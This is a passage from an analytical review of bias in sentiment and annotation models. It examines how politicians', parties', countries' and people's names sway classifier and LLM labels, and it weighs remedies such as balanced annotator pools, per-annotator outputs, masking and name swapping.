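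But as with the age-related tweets, deleting a text removes both its words and its label, so the bias could also come from hostile texts that the students rated accurately. This is plausible because the researchers had deliberately favoured emotional texts, and people tend to criticise whoever is in power. The writers included opposition politicians, critical journalists, and campaign groups for women's and gay rights, as well as government politicians and their supporters.

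Plisiecki and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with a statistical control. For each politician, they averaged the valence labels of the texts that mentioned that person and added the average to the regression. If hostile texts were the cause, the average should have accounted for much of the party gap, but the Civic Coalition's lead on names alone fell only from 5.83 to 5.69 points. The researchers conclude that this rules out the texts as the source.

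However, the control uses the same annotators' ratings, so it includes any shift they added because of a name. If the students had rated texts about the United Right 6 points too low, its politicians' averages would also be 6 points lower, and the control should have captured that. The result therefore counts equally against the annotators' politics and the texts as explanations.

The control was probably too imprecise to detect either cause. Labels vary by about 27 points, so an average over eight texts is typically off by almost 10 points (27/√8), which is enough to hide a real relationship. When the researchers used the average label as the only predictor, it did explain 17.5% of the variance, and politicians with lower average labels had lower scores.

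The published coefficients also make it possible to work out how the labels differed between parties. Adding a control changes a party's coefficient by the control's own coefficient (0.037 here) times the difference in the control between that party and the baseline group. For the Civic Coalition this gives

(5.83 − 5.69) / 0.037 ≈ 4

so the students had rated texts about its politicians about 4 points more positive than texts about United Right men. The deletion reduced the gap between these groups' names by a similar amount, 4.3 points. The labels could therefore account for what the deletion changed, but these figures can't separate the writers' contribution to the 4 points from the annotators'.

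### The annotators' opinions

The only direct information about the students' politics comes from a short questionnaire they received five months after the labelling. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the published study, reports the results in full. Fifteen of the 20 students replied. Five agreed that the government should reduce income differences, five disagreed and five were neutral. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish.

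If such progressive views had shaped the labels, the far-right Confederation should have scored low and the New Left high. But on names alone, the Confederation scored 6.2 points higher than the United Right's men, while the New Left scored only 3.0 points higher than them. The preprint acknowledges this problem and suggests that the students disliked the government more than they disliked the right. It also cites a Polish survey in which voters of different opposition parties resembled one another more than they resembled their own parties' leaders.

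Either suggestion could be right, but the questionnaire can't test them. It had no questions about the government or voting, and the answers were anonymous, so nobody can compare a student's opinions with their ratings.

The labels may explain the Confederation's high scores more simply. By the same calculation as for the Civic Coalition, the students had rated texts about Confederation politicians more than 30 points more positive than texts about United Right men. The researchers had collected posts from at least six Confederation politicians, who presumably wrote kindly about their colleagues. But with only about 14 texts, the Confederation's scores are weak evidence for this or any other explanation.

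### How the researchers defend their conclusion

In the published version, Plisiecki and colleagues concede that they lack detailed information about the annotators' politics. They moved the questionnaire to an appendix and call it tentative evidence. But they still attribute the bias to the annotation process because the deletion reduced the bias, the questionnaire is broadly consistent with it, and the bias does not follow the public's trust in the politicians.

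They take the lack of a link with trust to mean that the bias reflects the views of an unrepresentative group. The students are unrepresentative, but so are the journalists, politicians and campaigners who wrote many of the texts.

The published study also argues that the student annotators' agreement on valence, 0.60 where 1 is perfect, was too low for the bias to lie in the texts themselves. But that figure describes single ratings, and the model learned from averages of five, which had a reliability of 0.88 according to Plisiecki, Flakus and colleagues' study of the dataset. A political lean shared by all the students would also have raised their agreement, so low agreement is not evidence that they shared one.

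Plisiecki and colleagues are right that one can conclude the model is biased without knowing the annotators' opinions, because its scores differ between parties in otherwise identical sentences. But the remedy depends on the cause. Different annotators would help if the student annotators' politics were responsible, and a different selection of texts would help if the texts' writers were. The abstract of Plisiecki's later doctoral thesis, *Words, Vectors, and Feelings* (Plisiecki, 2025), calls the effect "rooted in the annotators' personal biases", which is a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports.

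### A relabelling experiment

New labels for the 459 texts could settle the question. One group of annotators would be United Right voters and another Civic Coalition voters. A third group, with a mix of opinions, would see an "X" in place of each politician's name. The researchers would train several models on each group's labels, keeping the real names in the texts and the original labels for the other 7,540 texts.

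If the students' politics caused the bias, the gap between the parties should shrink or reverse in the models trained on United Right voters' labels, and shrink in those trained on labels from annotators who could not see the names. If the cause lies in the texts, the gap should be about the same for all three groups. A partial reduction would show how much each source contributes. Hiding the names is an imperfect test because readers will sometimes guess who "X" is, but it would work even if voters of both parties disliked the same politicians.

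With five ratings per text, each group would give 2,295 ratings, which would cost about $110 at the students' rate of pay. Researchers could see how far the groups differed by comparing their average ratings before training a model.

### Consequences for political research

Whatever its source, such a bias can give different average scores to newspapers that write in exactly the same tone. Suppose one paper mentions United Right politicians in 60% of its political sentences and another in 20%, and all the other sentences mention opposition politicians. If the model scores sentences about the United Right 2.5 points too low, the first paper's average will be 1 point lower than the second's, because the difference in shares is 0.4 and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

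One point sounds negligible, but political researchers often analyse huge numbers of texts. With 20,000 sentences from each paper and a standard deviation of 27 points, the standard error of the difference is

27 × √(2/20,000) = 0.27

The difference is then 3.7 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.0002), and the researcher would confidently report that the first paper is more negative. Collecting more sentences makes the false result look more certain, because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

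The bias can also hide a real difference. If a newspaper's coverage of the opposition is 2.5 points harsher than its coverage of the United Right, the model will rate the two as equal.

A study that follows the coverage of one politician over time is safer, because a constant error cancels out when the researcher compares years. But a model keeps its bias until someone retrains it, so if the Polish model learned to score United Right politicians lower because they were in government, it will still do so now that they are in opposition.

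Researchers often make comparisons that this kind of error could distort. *Political emotionalization in large text corpora* uses a trained emotion model to trace how emotions in Hungarian parliamentary speeches changed between 1998 and 2022. If such a model rated text as more negative because it named a minister, speeches would seem to grow more negative whenever members mentioned ministers more often, even if their tone stayed the same. There is no evidence that this model has such a bias, but a high accuracy score would not rule it out.

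Language models can separate a speaker's tone from their attitude to a particular person or party. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) used a language model to score how speakers felt about each politician they mentioned, then grouped the scores by party. Grouping cancels out random errors, but not errors that affect a whole party.

*Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) examined how the news site Nation.Cymru writes about Welsh parties. A dedicated sentiment model handled sentences such as "Plaid criticised the devastating policy" poorly, because the negative word does not describe Plaid, so the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. This prevents that kind of mistake, but the input to Claude still includes the party's name, and any lean Claude has towards or against the party would affect the comparison.

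Labelling errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion even when names are not involved. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used language models to label tweets about abortion. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion. One model labelled only 27.9% as opposed and two others 43.9%, because they labelled too many tweets neutral. A researcher who relied on any of the three would report that opponents were in the minority.

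Plisiecki and colleagues advise treating every trained sentiment model as biased until someone shows otherwise, and suggest word lists as a safer alternative. Their advice is reasonable for studies that compare parties, but the audit covers only one model in one language, so it doesn't show how common or large such biases are elsewhere.

### The search for replications

No independent team seems to have repeated the audit. The closest follow-up is Plisiecki's own 2026 study, which used the same politicians, texts and labels to test a new model. This model receives each word's emotional value and grammatical role, but not the word itself. Party and gender explained 8% of the variance in its scores for names alone, 14% in neutral sentences and 10% in political ones, all less than one would expect from noise.

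This result does not show whether the original bias came from the annotators' opinions of the politicians or from the writers', because a model that cannot recognise a politician's name can learn neither. Plisiecki also warns that the test may have missed some remaining bias. Given only names, the model still scored the two women 8.1 points above their male colleagues, compared with 9.8 in the original model.

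Audits of other countries' sentiment classifiers for party bias also appear to be rare, although *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) has tested large language models' ratings of named people for political bias. Peters argues in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) that democratic societies have weaker norms against political bias than against gender or racial bias. Developers may therefore feel less pressure to test for it, even though the test needs little more than a list of politicians and a few sentences.

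## When a language model does the scoring or the labelling

A large language model can score sentiment from an instruction alone. This removes the bias that would come from annotating a sentiment dataset for the purpose, but the model can still be biased. During pretraining, it learns to associate names and parties with the words that surround them. Companies then train it to produce answers like those that people wrote or rated highly. These people's backgrounds and opinions may also affect the model, although they mostly judge whole answers rather than the sentiment of a text. The training texts may also include published sentiment datasets, in which case the model can pick up bias from older annotators' labels without anyone noticing.

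Comparing a model before and after tuning would help separate these sources. The tests of political and national bias that follow used only tuned models, so they can show the direction of a model's bias but not its source.

### Politicians' names in six languages

The largest of these tests is *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, by Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu. They took 450 sentences from European news articles, split equally between positive, neutral and negative mentions of a politician, and put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence. Seven models labelled the sentiment towards the named person in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, which gave nearly 25 million labels.

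To measure how far the labels depended on the name, the researchers used entropy, which is zero when all the labels agree and grows as they spread out:

*H* = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over the three labels)

where *p* is the share of names that got each label. Suppose a model labels a sentence neutral for eight names out of ten and negative for the other two. Then *H* is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or 0.72. The maximum, with the names split evenly over the three labels, is 1.58. A model's inconsistency is the average of *H* over all the sentences, so if a second sentence gets the same label for every name, the average for the two is 0.36.

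A model that labels everything neutral has an inconsistency of zero but is useless, so the study also reports accuracy. Entropy also doesn't show whether the two names with negative labels belong to the far right or have nothing in common. To find the direction of the bias, the researchers compared average sentiment between party families.

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. On average, the models labelled politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more positively, and politicians of the right and far right more negatively. The gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, though Aya, a model trained specifically for many languages, also showed clear gaps in Arabic. Aya's developers relied heavily on translated training data, which may have transferred the bias.

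Some individual scores were far from zero. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), Donald Trump averaged −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Adolf Hitler −0.81, while John F. Kennedy averaged 0.13. A model would score −0.23 if it labelled 23 of every 100 balanced sentences one step too low.

The overall direction is well supported, but some details are less certain. The published p-values for GPT-4o-mini are identical in English and Chinese to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. In whichever language the values are correct, GPT-4o-mini rated far-right politicians significantly higher than right-wing ones and about the same as centrists, unlike most of the other results. The prompt may also have contributed slightly to the overall pattern, because one of its nine labelled examples was about Le Pen and was labelled negative.

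Not every sentence that passed the screening was neutral about who might appear in it. One reports a recommendation that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties. Replacing Mussolini with Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, changes what the sentence claims, and a careful reader might well label it differently.

The larger models showed more political bias. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen with 72 billion scored far-right politicians lower, and left-wing politicians higher, than the versions with 8 and 7 billion did. The larger Qwen's labels also agreed more closely across languages. The researchers suggest that larger models absorb more of the patterns in their training data, which is plausible, though two pairs of models are limited evidence. A more capable model is not automatically fairer. With the same nine examples in English, the larger Llama was both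 more accurate (an F1 of 0.73 against 0.59) and more biased than the smaller one.

The researchers then had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician, matching the person's gender, birth year and country. With the invented names, the gaps between party families largely disappeared, inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The bias must therefore come mainly from what the models have learned about the real people. The researchers attribute it to the politicians' politics, but an invented name also removes the influence of anything else the models have learned about a person, including scandals and crimes.

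Some bias remained. Invented female names scored 0.03 above the average and invented male names 0.01 below it, and three of the ten lowest-scoring names began with Vladimir. The gender gap explains little of the political gap. Men made up 90% of the far-right politicians and 75% of the whole list. With a gap of 0.04 between the sexes, that higher share of men would lower the far-right average by less than 0.01.

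The direction matches chatbots' answers to policy questions. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several widely used models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election, and all of them scored at the centre or to the left of it. Colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands found the same. This is not evidence about sentiment scores, since a model could give left-wing answers on policy and still correctly label a hostile sentence about a left-wing politician.

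### Party names sway models too

In the Austrian experiment on immigration statements, only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party changed people's labels. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same 200 statements and instructions to two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Meta (Llama 3 and 3.1). Each model labelled every statement ten times with each party named as the source and ten times with no party named.

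All four models showed bias in the same direction as people had. On average, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label, meaning in favour of immigration, by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a "negative" one by 17.2 points. Unlike with people, the mainstream parties' names also affected the labels. The Social Democrats' name made "positive" 6.7 points more likely, and the conservative People's Party's name had a smaller effect in the other direction.

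Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names sway models more than they sway people. The regression coefficients for the Greens' name, 2.37 in models and 0.96 in people, aren't comparable, because each measures a shift relative to the random variation in the labels, and a model that repeats itself has far less of that variation than ten people do. With the Freedom Party's name attached, the OpenAI models were about 25 percentage points more likely than people to choose "negative", but they also chose it more often than people did when no party was named, so not all of that gap can be attributed to the name.

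The changes in individual labels are better evidence. Adding the Social Democrats' name to statements that GPT-4o had labelled neutral turned 18% of them positive and none negative, in line with the party's reputation. People changed labels about equally often in both directions, which is what carelessness or ordinary uncertainty would produce.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not help. Their labels still depended on the names, and their bias towards "positive" for the Greens and the Social Democrats became somewhat stronger.

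The topic made a difference, though. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test on 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly about less divisive issues, no party's name had a consistent effect of its own. GPT-3.5 became more negative when any party was named, and GPT-4o less negative. Party names seem to matter mainly where a model has learned what the party usually says. The second set was labelled for sentiment, so it is closer to ordinary sentiment analysis than the immigration statements are.

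A party's name can help a model interpret an ambiguous statement. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise of help or a threat, and the speaker's party is a fair clue to which. Using the name becomes a problem when the researcher wants to find out whether the parties talk differently, because the labels then partly reflect the model's existing associations with each party. An ordinary accuracy check can miss this if it averages over all the statements. GPT-4o's agreement with human labels was 0.68 on statements carrying the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on the same statements carrying the Freedom Party's.

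### Countries and neutral statements

Country names have a similar effect. Choczyńska (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on Polish headlines about the economy and found that the score for the same sentence changed consistently with the country it mentioned. Gender and party had weaker effects. DistilBERT made the same kind of error with films made in France and Afghanistan. Score differences are harder to interpret in economic news, because the country can change what a headline means. For example, 20% inflation would be good news in a country where it had been 200%, but very bad news in Germany.

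Models also assign sentiment to texts that express none. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) call this polarity association bias. In one example, GPT-3.5 labelled as negative a remark expressing surprise that tomorrow is Monday, on the grounds that the writer must be dreading work or school.

They gave five models 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments that annotators had labelled neutral. For comparison, they ran a RoBERTa classifier trained on labelled tweets from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of neutral texts that each model labelled positive or negative.

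| Model | Tweets labelled positive | Tweets labelled negative | Comments labelled positive | Comments labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on tweets) | 14.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 10.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 60.4 |

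Even GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five, mislabelled 62% of the neutral tweets. Chen and colleagues write that all five models tended to mistake neutral tweets for positive ones, but their figures show this clearly for only three. DeepSeek's errors were split evenly between positive and negative, and GPT-4 Turbo's were slightly more often negative.

They attribute the errors mainly to associations learned in pretraining. Differences in how each dataset defines "neutral" are at least as likely to explain much of the problem. RoBERTa had learned the boundary used for tweets, and its error rate rose from 27% to 57% when it moved to Reddit comments. The prompted models had not been shown the boundary for either dataset. Still, all five did worse than RoBERTa even on the Reddit comments, where the boundary was new to RoBERTa too, so an unfamiliar boundary may not be the whole explanation.

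Chen and colleagues sorted the neutral texts by the share of words from a category, such as work, family, religion or death, to see whether particular words were linked to the errors. They split the ranking into groups, calculated each group's error rate and correlated it with the share of such words. The correlations were moderate to strong, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation between texts. If the error rate rose from 70% in the first group to 74% in the last, the correlation could be close to 1, although the words would barely help predict an error on any single text. The researchers also warn that the correlations do not establish a cause.

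If the associations are real, they would distort comparisons between groups of people. A community that writes more about illness or religion would seem more emotional than it is, even if its texts contained no names or group words. Models can also apply a label too rarely. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Zephyr, one of the three models, systematically avoided labelling texts as harmful.

### First names and newer models

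The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. A more recent audit, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, includes GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. In it, Petter Törnberg asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about people described in short biographies, changing only their first names.

The effects of names were consistent but mostly small. When asked whether a person was aggressive, 18 of the 19 models answered "yes" more often if the name was typical of Black Americans, but the average difference was 1.2 percentage points and was significant in only one model. For self-discipline, the gap was 6 points against Black names and was significant in seven models. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, 116 were significant after correction. The agreement among 18 models is weaker evidence than 18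 independent results would be, because eight of the 19 models come from OpenAI and all 19 were given the same names and biographies.

On one question, the models showed the opposite bias. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable if the name was Black or Arab, by 3 and 8 points on average. Törnberg suggests that companies overcorrected when they tuned their models against discrimination in hiring by name, which outsiders can easily test. Consistent with this, when the cue was African American Vernacular English instead of a name, all 19 models rated the writer less hireable, by 31 points on average, and the text angrier. If the explanation is right, human ratings can remove a bias where people look for it and leave it elsewhere, but the audit did not compare the models before and after tuning.

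A test that uses a single demographic cue can mislead. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit descriptions of the user in prompts about health, salaries and the law, and found that the conclusion about bias depended on the cue.

### Whose judgements a model's labels resemble

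Many researchers now use language models in place of annotators because they are cheap and, in several studies that Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite, more accurate than human coders. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) examined whose labels the models reproduce. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how offensive or polite the texts in POPQUORN were on a five-point scale, without assigning them a persona. They then measured how far each model's ratings were from those of individual annotators.

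Both models' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of white annotators, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance grew by 0.01 points per year of the annotator's age. Schäfer and colleagues call these effects small, but 0.01 per year adds up to a 0.4-point difference between annotators aged 25 and 65, twice the difference by race. Gender made no significant difference. For politeness, the models' ratings were furthest from those of people who had not finished high school, but that group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings.

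These distances do not show that the models have learned the perspective of young white Americans. Black annotators and people over 60 tended to give higher offensiveness ratings in this dataset, so a model that rated most comments low would be further from both groups even if it had learned nothing about anyone's perspective. Traits also explained very little of the distance overall, and the researchers found no clear default persona.

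One apparent remedy is to describe in the prompt the annotator the model should imitate. When Schäfer and colleagues gave an annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education, the ratings shifted by 0.16 to 0.25 points on average. But they shifted by similar amounts, and sometimes more, when the prompt gave an irrelevant description with a zodiac sign and a house number, so much of the change came from adding any description at all. The researchers argue that only the demographic details had systematic effects. For example, the older the person described, the further Claude's politeness ratings moved from its default.

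In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to imitate groups from real examples. They used five datasets, including the 60,000 sentiment labels that Díaz and colleagues collected to study age bias. They trained Llama 3 to predict the label a particular person would give a text. One version received only the text, another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an ID number for the annotator.

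When the model predicted how annotators from the training data would label new texts, the annotators' traits improved the predictions a little and their ID numbers improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID number alone. For annotators who had not appeared in training, adding traits to the text barely improved the predictions.

Traits had seemed to help because they could identify individual annotators. In a further comparison, the improvement was largest for annotators with a unique combination of traits, and there was no consistent gain for combinations that many people shared. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model learns how she in particular tends to answer.

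A developer therefore can't expect to make up for missing older or Black annotators by instructing a model to answer as if it were one. This may reflect the data rather than a flaw in the model. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that in earlier work on several such datasets, annotators' traits explained less than 10% of the variation in labels, so there may be little for a model to learn.

### When the labels train another model

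Running a large model on millions of texts is expensive, so developers often have it label several thousand and then train a small classifier on those labels. Horych, Mandl and colleagues studied this approach for detecting media bias in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. The small classifier learns from these labels just as it would from human ones, so if the large model labels texts differently because they mention a particular name or topic, the classifier learns to do the same.

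A classifier may inherit a shift even more directly from a language model than from a group of people, because the model is the only labeller. Suppose five people rate texts about a politician called Novak. One rates them 10 points too low, one 4 points too low, one correctly, one 2 points too high and one 6 points too high. Their errors partly cancel, so their average is only 1.2 points too low. If a model consistently rates the same texts 6 points too low, averaging five of its ratings removes only the random variation. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, the two Llama models gave almost identical labels in all ten runs, and combining runs by majority vote did not bring any model's labels closer to the human ones overall.

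In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared training labels from language models with those from human annotators. The task was to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Like sentiment analysis, it depends on a similar distinction between a speaker's attitude and the topic. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open model released in 2026, each labelled 25,974 comments. Paid annotators labelled 5,000, of which 3,800 were used for training and the rest for development and testing.

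Small classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better on the human-labelled test comments than those trained on human labels, largely because there were many more GPT-5.2 labels. These cost $28 in total, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels.

The result depended on how the researchers asked the question. In the successful version, GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the annotators: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. It marked 21.8% of the comments as hostile. When given a single overall question instead, it marked 30.2% of the same comments as hostile. Qwen3.5 marked 30.6% even with the two questions.

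Hakimi and colleagues note that 21.8% is close to the 21.7% that people marked as hostile in the comments set aside for development and testing. But they had chosen the comments for annotation so that 40% were likely cases of hostility, compared with 30.2% in the full collection. People would probably have marked less than 21.7% of the full collection as hostile, so even GPT-5.2's better version may have marked somewhat too many comments.

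Only that version had the same balance between false alarms and missed cases as the human labels. The others flagged too many comments about border control and competition for jobs and resources. A classifier trained on their labels can learn to treat those topics as signs of hostility, and would then wrongly flag people who want stricter borders but have said nothing against immigrants. This political bias would not have come from human annotators, but a developer who saw only the small classifier could easily think it had.

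The study shows that labels from a 2026 model can still skew by topic. It did not swap parties, politicians or countries, so it does not show whether Qwen3.5 shares the biases that the older models showed in those tests.

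## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

A developer can try to reduce a classifier's bias when choosing annotators, collecting labels, selecting texts or training the model. Each remedy addresses only some sources of bias, so a developer who does not know the source may waste effort on one that does nothing. Few researchers have measured these effects in sentiment classifiers, so some of the evidence comes from related tasks such as detecting hate speech.

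### Choosing annotators

In a balanced pool of annotators, opposite leanings cancel out when the developer averages the labels. But if most of the population dislikes the politician Novak, a pool that matches the population will usually still rate texts about Novak too low, so the developer has to decide whom the pool should represent.

Plisiecki and colleagues object that nobody yet knows which traits matter, and that balancing many of them takes a very large team. Two genders, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three political camps make 120 combinations, so five people in each would require 600 annotators, compared with the 20 used for the Polish model. Balancing each trait separately takes far fewer people, but it works only if the traits act independently. In one of the hate-speech datasets that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed, age had opposite effects among conservatives and liberals.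 Plisiecki and colleagues accept that balancing may be practical when a study is concerned with one clearly defined bias.

Balancing also cannot remove a bias that all the groups share. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, looked for shared biases in how people judge faces. They recruited 98 people, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, half of them women. Each participant saw 14 portraits, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex, and used a slider from low to high to estimate the income of the person pictured. They also rated qualities such as warmth, competence and status.

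The estimates depended strongly on the ethnicity of the person in the portrait, while labellers from different ethnic groups gave similar estimates overall. The gaps between portraits also varied somewhat with the labeller's ethnicity, but according to the published statistics, the portrait's ethnicity alone accounted for more than three times as much variation as this interaction. A pool of labellers balanced by ethnicity would average out the interaction but leave the larger effect of the portrait's ethnicity. The labeller's sex made no significant difference.

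Haliburton and colleagues conclude that a diverse pool of annotators may not be enough. Their experiment, in which annotators judged income from portraits, supports this. But it does not measure how wrong the labels were, because nobody knew the real incomes. It also used only eight portraits per ethnic group, so some of the differences may come from particular photographs. A face contains little information about income, so stereotypes probably influence these judgments more than judgments about a sentence whose words express a feeling.

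A community-specific pool of annotators consists of people from the group that wrote the texts or that the texts are about. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled gang-related tweets differently from graduate students. The measured benefits are modest so far. In Li and colleagues' study, annotators who resembled the writers recognised only slightly more of the writers' emotions. In Goyal and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels scored higher than the control model on one test set and lower on another.

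A cheaper option is to hide names from annotators but keep the names in the training texts. In an experiment by van der Velden and colleagues, this made labels of vague statements more accurate. It doesn't correct existing labels or remove any hostility in the texts.

### Collecting and keeping labels

Labels from the writers themselves avoid outside annotators' misreadings, but bias from the texts and from pretraining remains. LEIA was trained on writers' own mood tags and still made more errors on men's posts. Such labels are also available only where a platform collects them or a researcher can ask the writers.

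Developers can also publish every annotator's answers instead of only the aggregated label. This doesn't change any model by itself, but it lets others compare groups of annotators, reweight them or train on the individual answers. Davani and colleagues recommend releasing the answers anonymously and with consent, and having each annotator label enough texts to show a consistent pattern. Collecting that many labels from each person makes privacy harder to protect, because a long series of labels on sensitive texts reveals a lot about the annotator.

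### A model with one output per annotator

Davani and colleagues trained a model on the annotators' individual answers. BERT converts each text into 768 numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's answer, such as whether the text is hate speech.

During training, the model's error on a text is the sum of its errors in predicting each annotator's label for that text. If only annotators 3, 7 and 12 labelled it, training on it adjusts the output layers for those three and BERT, which all the annotators share. For a new text, the model predicts every annotator's answer and takes a majority vote. The usual method is to take the majority vote before training, so the model never receives the individual answers.

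The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. An ordinary BERT classifier trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 57.3 out of 100 and took 20.5 minutes to train. The new model scored 59.5 and took 22.3 minutes. Eighteen separate models took 158 minutes to train and scored only 53.5, presumably because each learned from one person's labels alone.

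The new model made fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech. Of the posts it flagged, 59% had a hateful majority label, compared with 50% for the ordinary classifier. It found 60% of the hateful posts, while the ordinary classifier found 69%. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts. About 1,130 of these were harmless posts that only the ordinary classifier flagged, and most of them contained particular words, such as slurs or the names of social groups. About 430 others were hateful posts that only the ordinary classifier found.

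Fewer false alarms on posts that name a group could mean that the model is less biased, or only that it flags fewer posts of every kind. Davani and colleagues did not run a paired-sentence test to separate these explanations.

The method brought no clear gain on emotions, which are closer to sentiment. With Reddit comments labelled by 82 people, it did better than the ordinary classifier on joy and sadness and worse on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 comments, too few to train an output layer. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four of the six emotions. However, no difference exceeded 2 points, and the scores varied at least that much between training runs.

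The separate outputs are more useful for finding texts on which people would disagree. Davani and colleagues multiply the share of predicted "yes" answers by the share of "no" answers. The result is 0.25, the maximum, if 9 of the 18 predicted answers are "yes", and about 0.10 if only 2 are. On the Gab posts, this value averaged 0.05 when the model's final label was correct and 0.17 when it was wrong. A service could therefore send texts with a high value to a human reviewer.

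The final vote still follows the majority. If 14 of the 18 annotators mark down texts that name Novak, most of the outputs will too, and the final label will still lean negative. A user can give the other four more weight, since their predicted answers are still available. But Davani and colleagues warn that a developer who adjusts the weights only to match the majority label better may exclude the annotators who disagree with it most often, leaving minority views with less influence than they have under ordinary voting. Elsewhere they suggest keeping only the best-performing outputs, which carries the same risk if performance is measured by agreement with the majority.

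The method needs a small number of annotators who each label many examples. In Díaz and colleagues' sentiment dataset on ageing, the labels are spread across many people, so each person contributed only a few. For such datasets, Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who label alike and giving each group one output.

Another option is to describe the annotators by their traits. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues, 2025) did this for four tasks, including irony and sarcasm detection. Traits generally improved the predictions, but sometimes a single trait worked better than the full set. In two of the four datasets, only four people supplied all the labels, so a trait such as nationality could simply identify a person. Orlikowski and colleagues found the same problem in larger datasets.

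### Deleting, masking and swapping

Deleting the texts that mentioned a group greatly reduced the bias in the experiments on age and on Polish politicians. This works whether the bias came from the labels or the texts, but it also discards everything else the model could have learned from those texts. Plisiecki and colleagues do not recommend it as a remedy, since indirect mentions and associations from pretraining remain.

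Masking replaces each name in a text with a neutral marker such as PERSON. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that if the developer masks names only in the training data, the texts people later submit will still contain names, and the gender associations can return. Masking names in both is safer, because two sentences that differ only in a masked name become identical and must get the same score.

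Masking names prevents the model from telling "the Mandela of our town" from "the Madoff of our town". It also leaves descriptions such as "the former prime minister" in place. For ordinary news sentences the loss of accuracy may be small, since language models usually became slightly more accurate when Elbouanani and colleagues replaced politicians' names with invented ones.

In name swapping, the developer copies each text, replaces the name with another and gives the copy the same label. The names stay in the texts but no longer help to predict the label. Suppose 100 texts about a politician, Novak, have an average label of 44 and 100 texts about a rival, Kowalska, have an average of 50. After swapping, each name appears in 200 texts with an average label of 47. Swapping removes the difference whether it came from the annotators' opinions or from writers who were more hostile to Novak.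 Both politicians may still score lower than a third whom the developer left out of the swap.

*It's All in the Name* (2019) paired the 2,500 most frequent American first names of each gender for swapping, matching them by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. Matching on gender alone would pair a frequent name like James with a rare one like Sybil, and swapping them would greatly change how often each name occurs in the data.

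The measured effects are mixed, and none comes from sentiment analysis. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) classified people's occupations from short biographies. The original classifier was 86.4% accurate, and its chance of recognising someone's occupation differed between men and women by about 14 percentage points on average. Adding gender-swapped biographies to the training data made it fairer without lowering its accuracy. However, a computer rewrote the biographies, and training only on rewrites that kept the original gender cut accuracy to 81.5%. Developers therefore do better to add swapped texts to the originals than to replace the originals with them.

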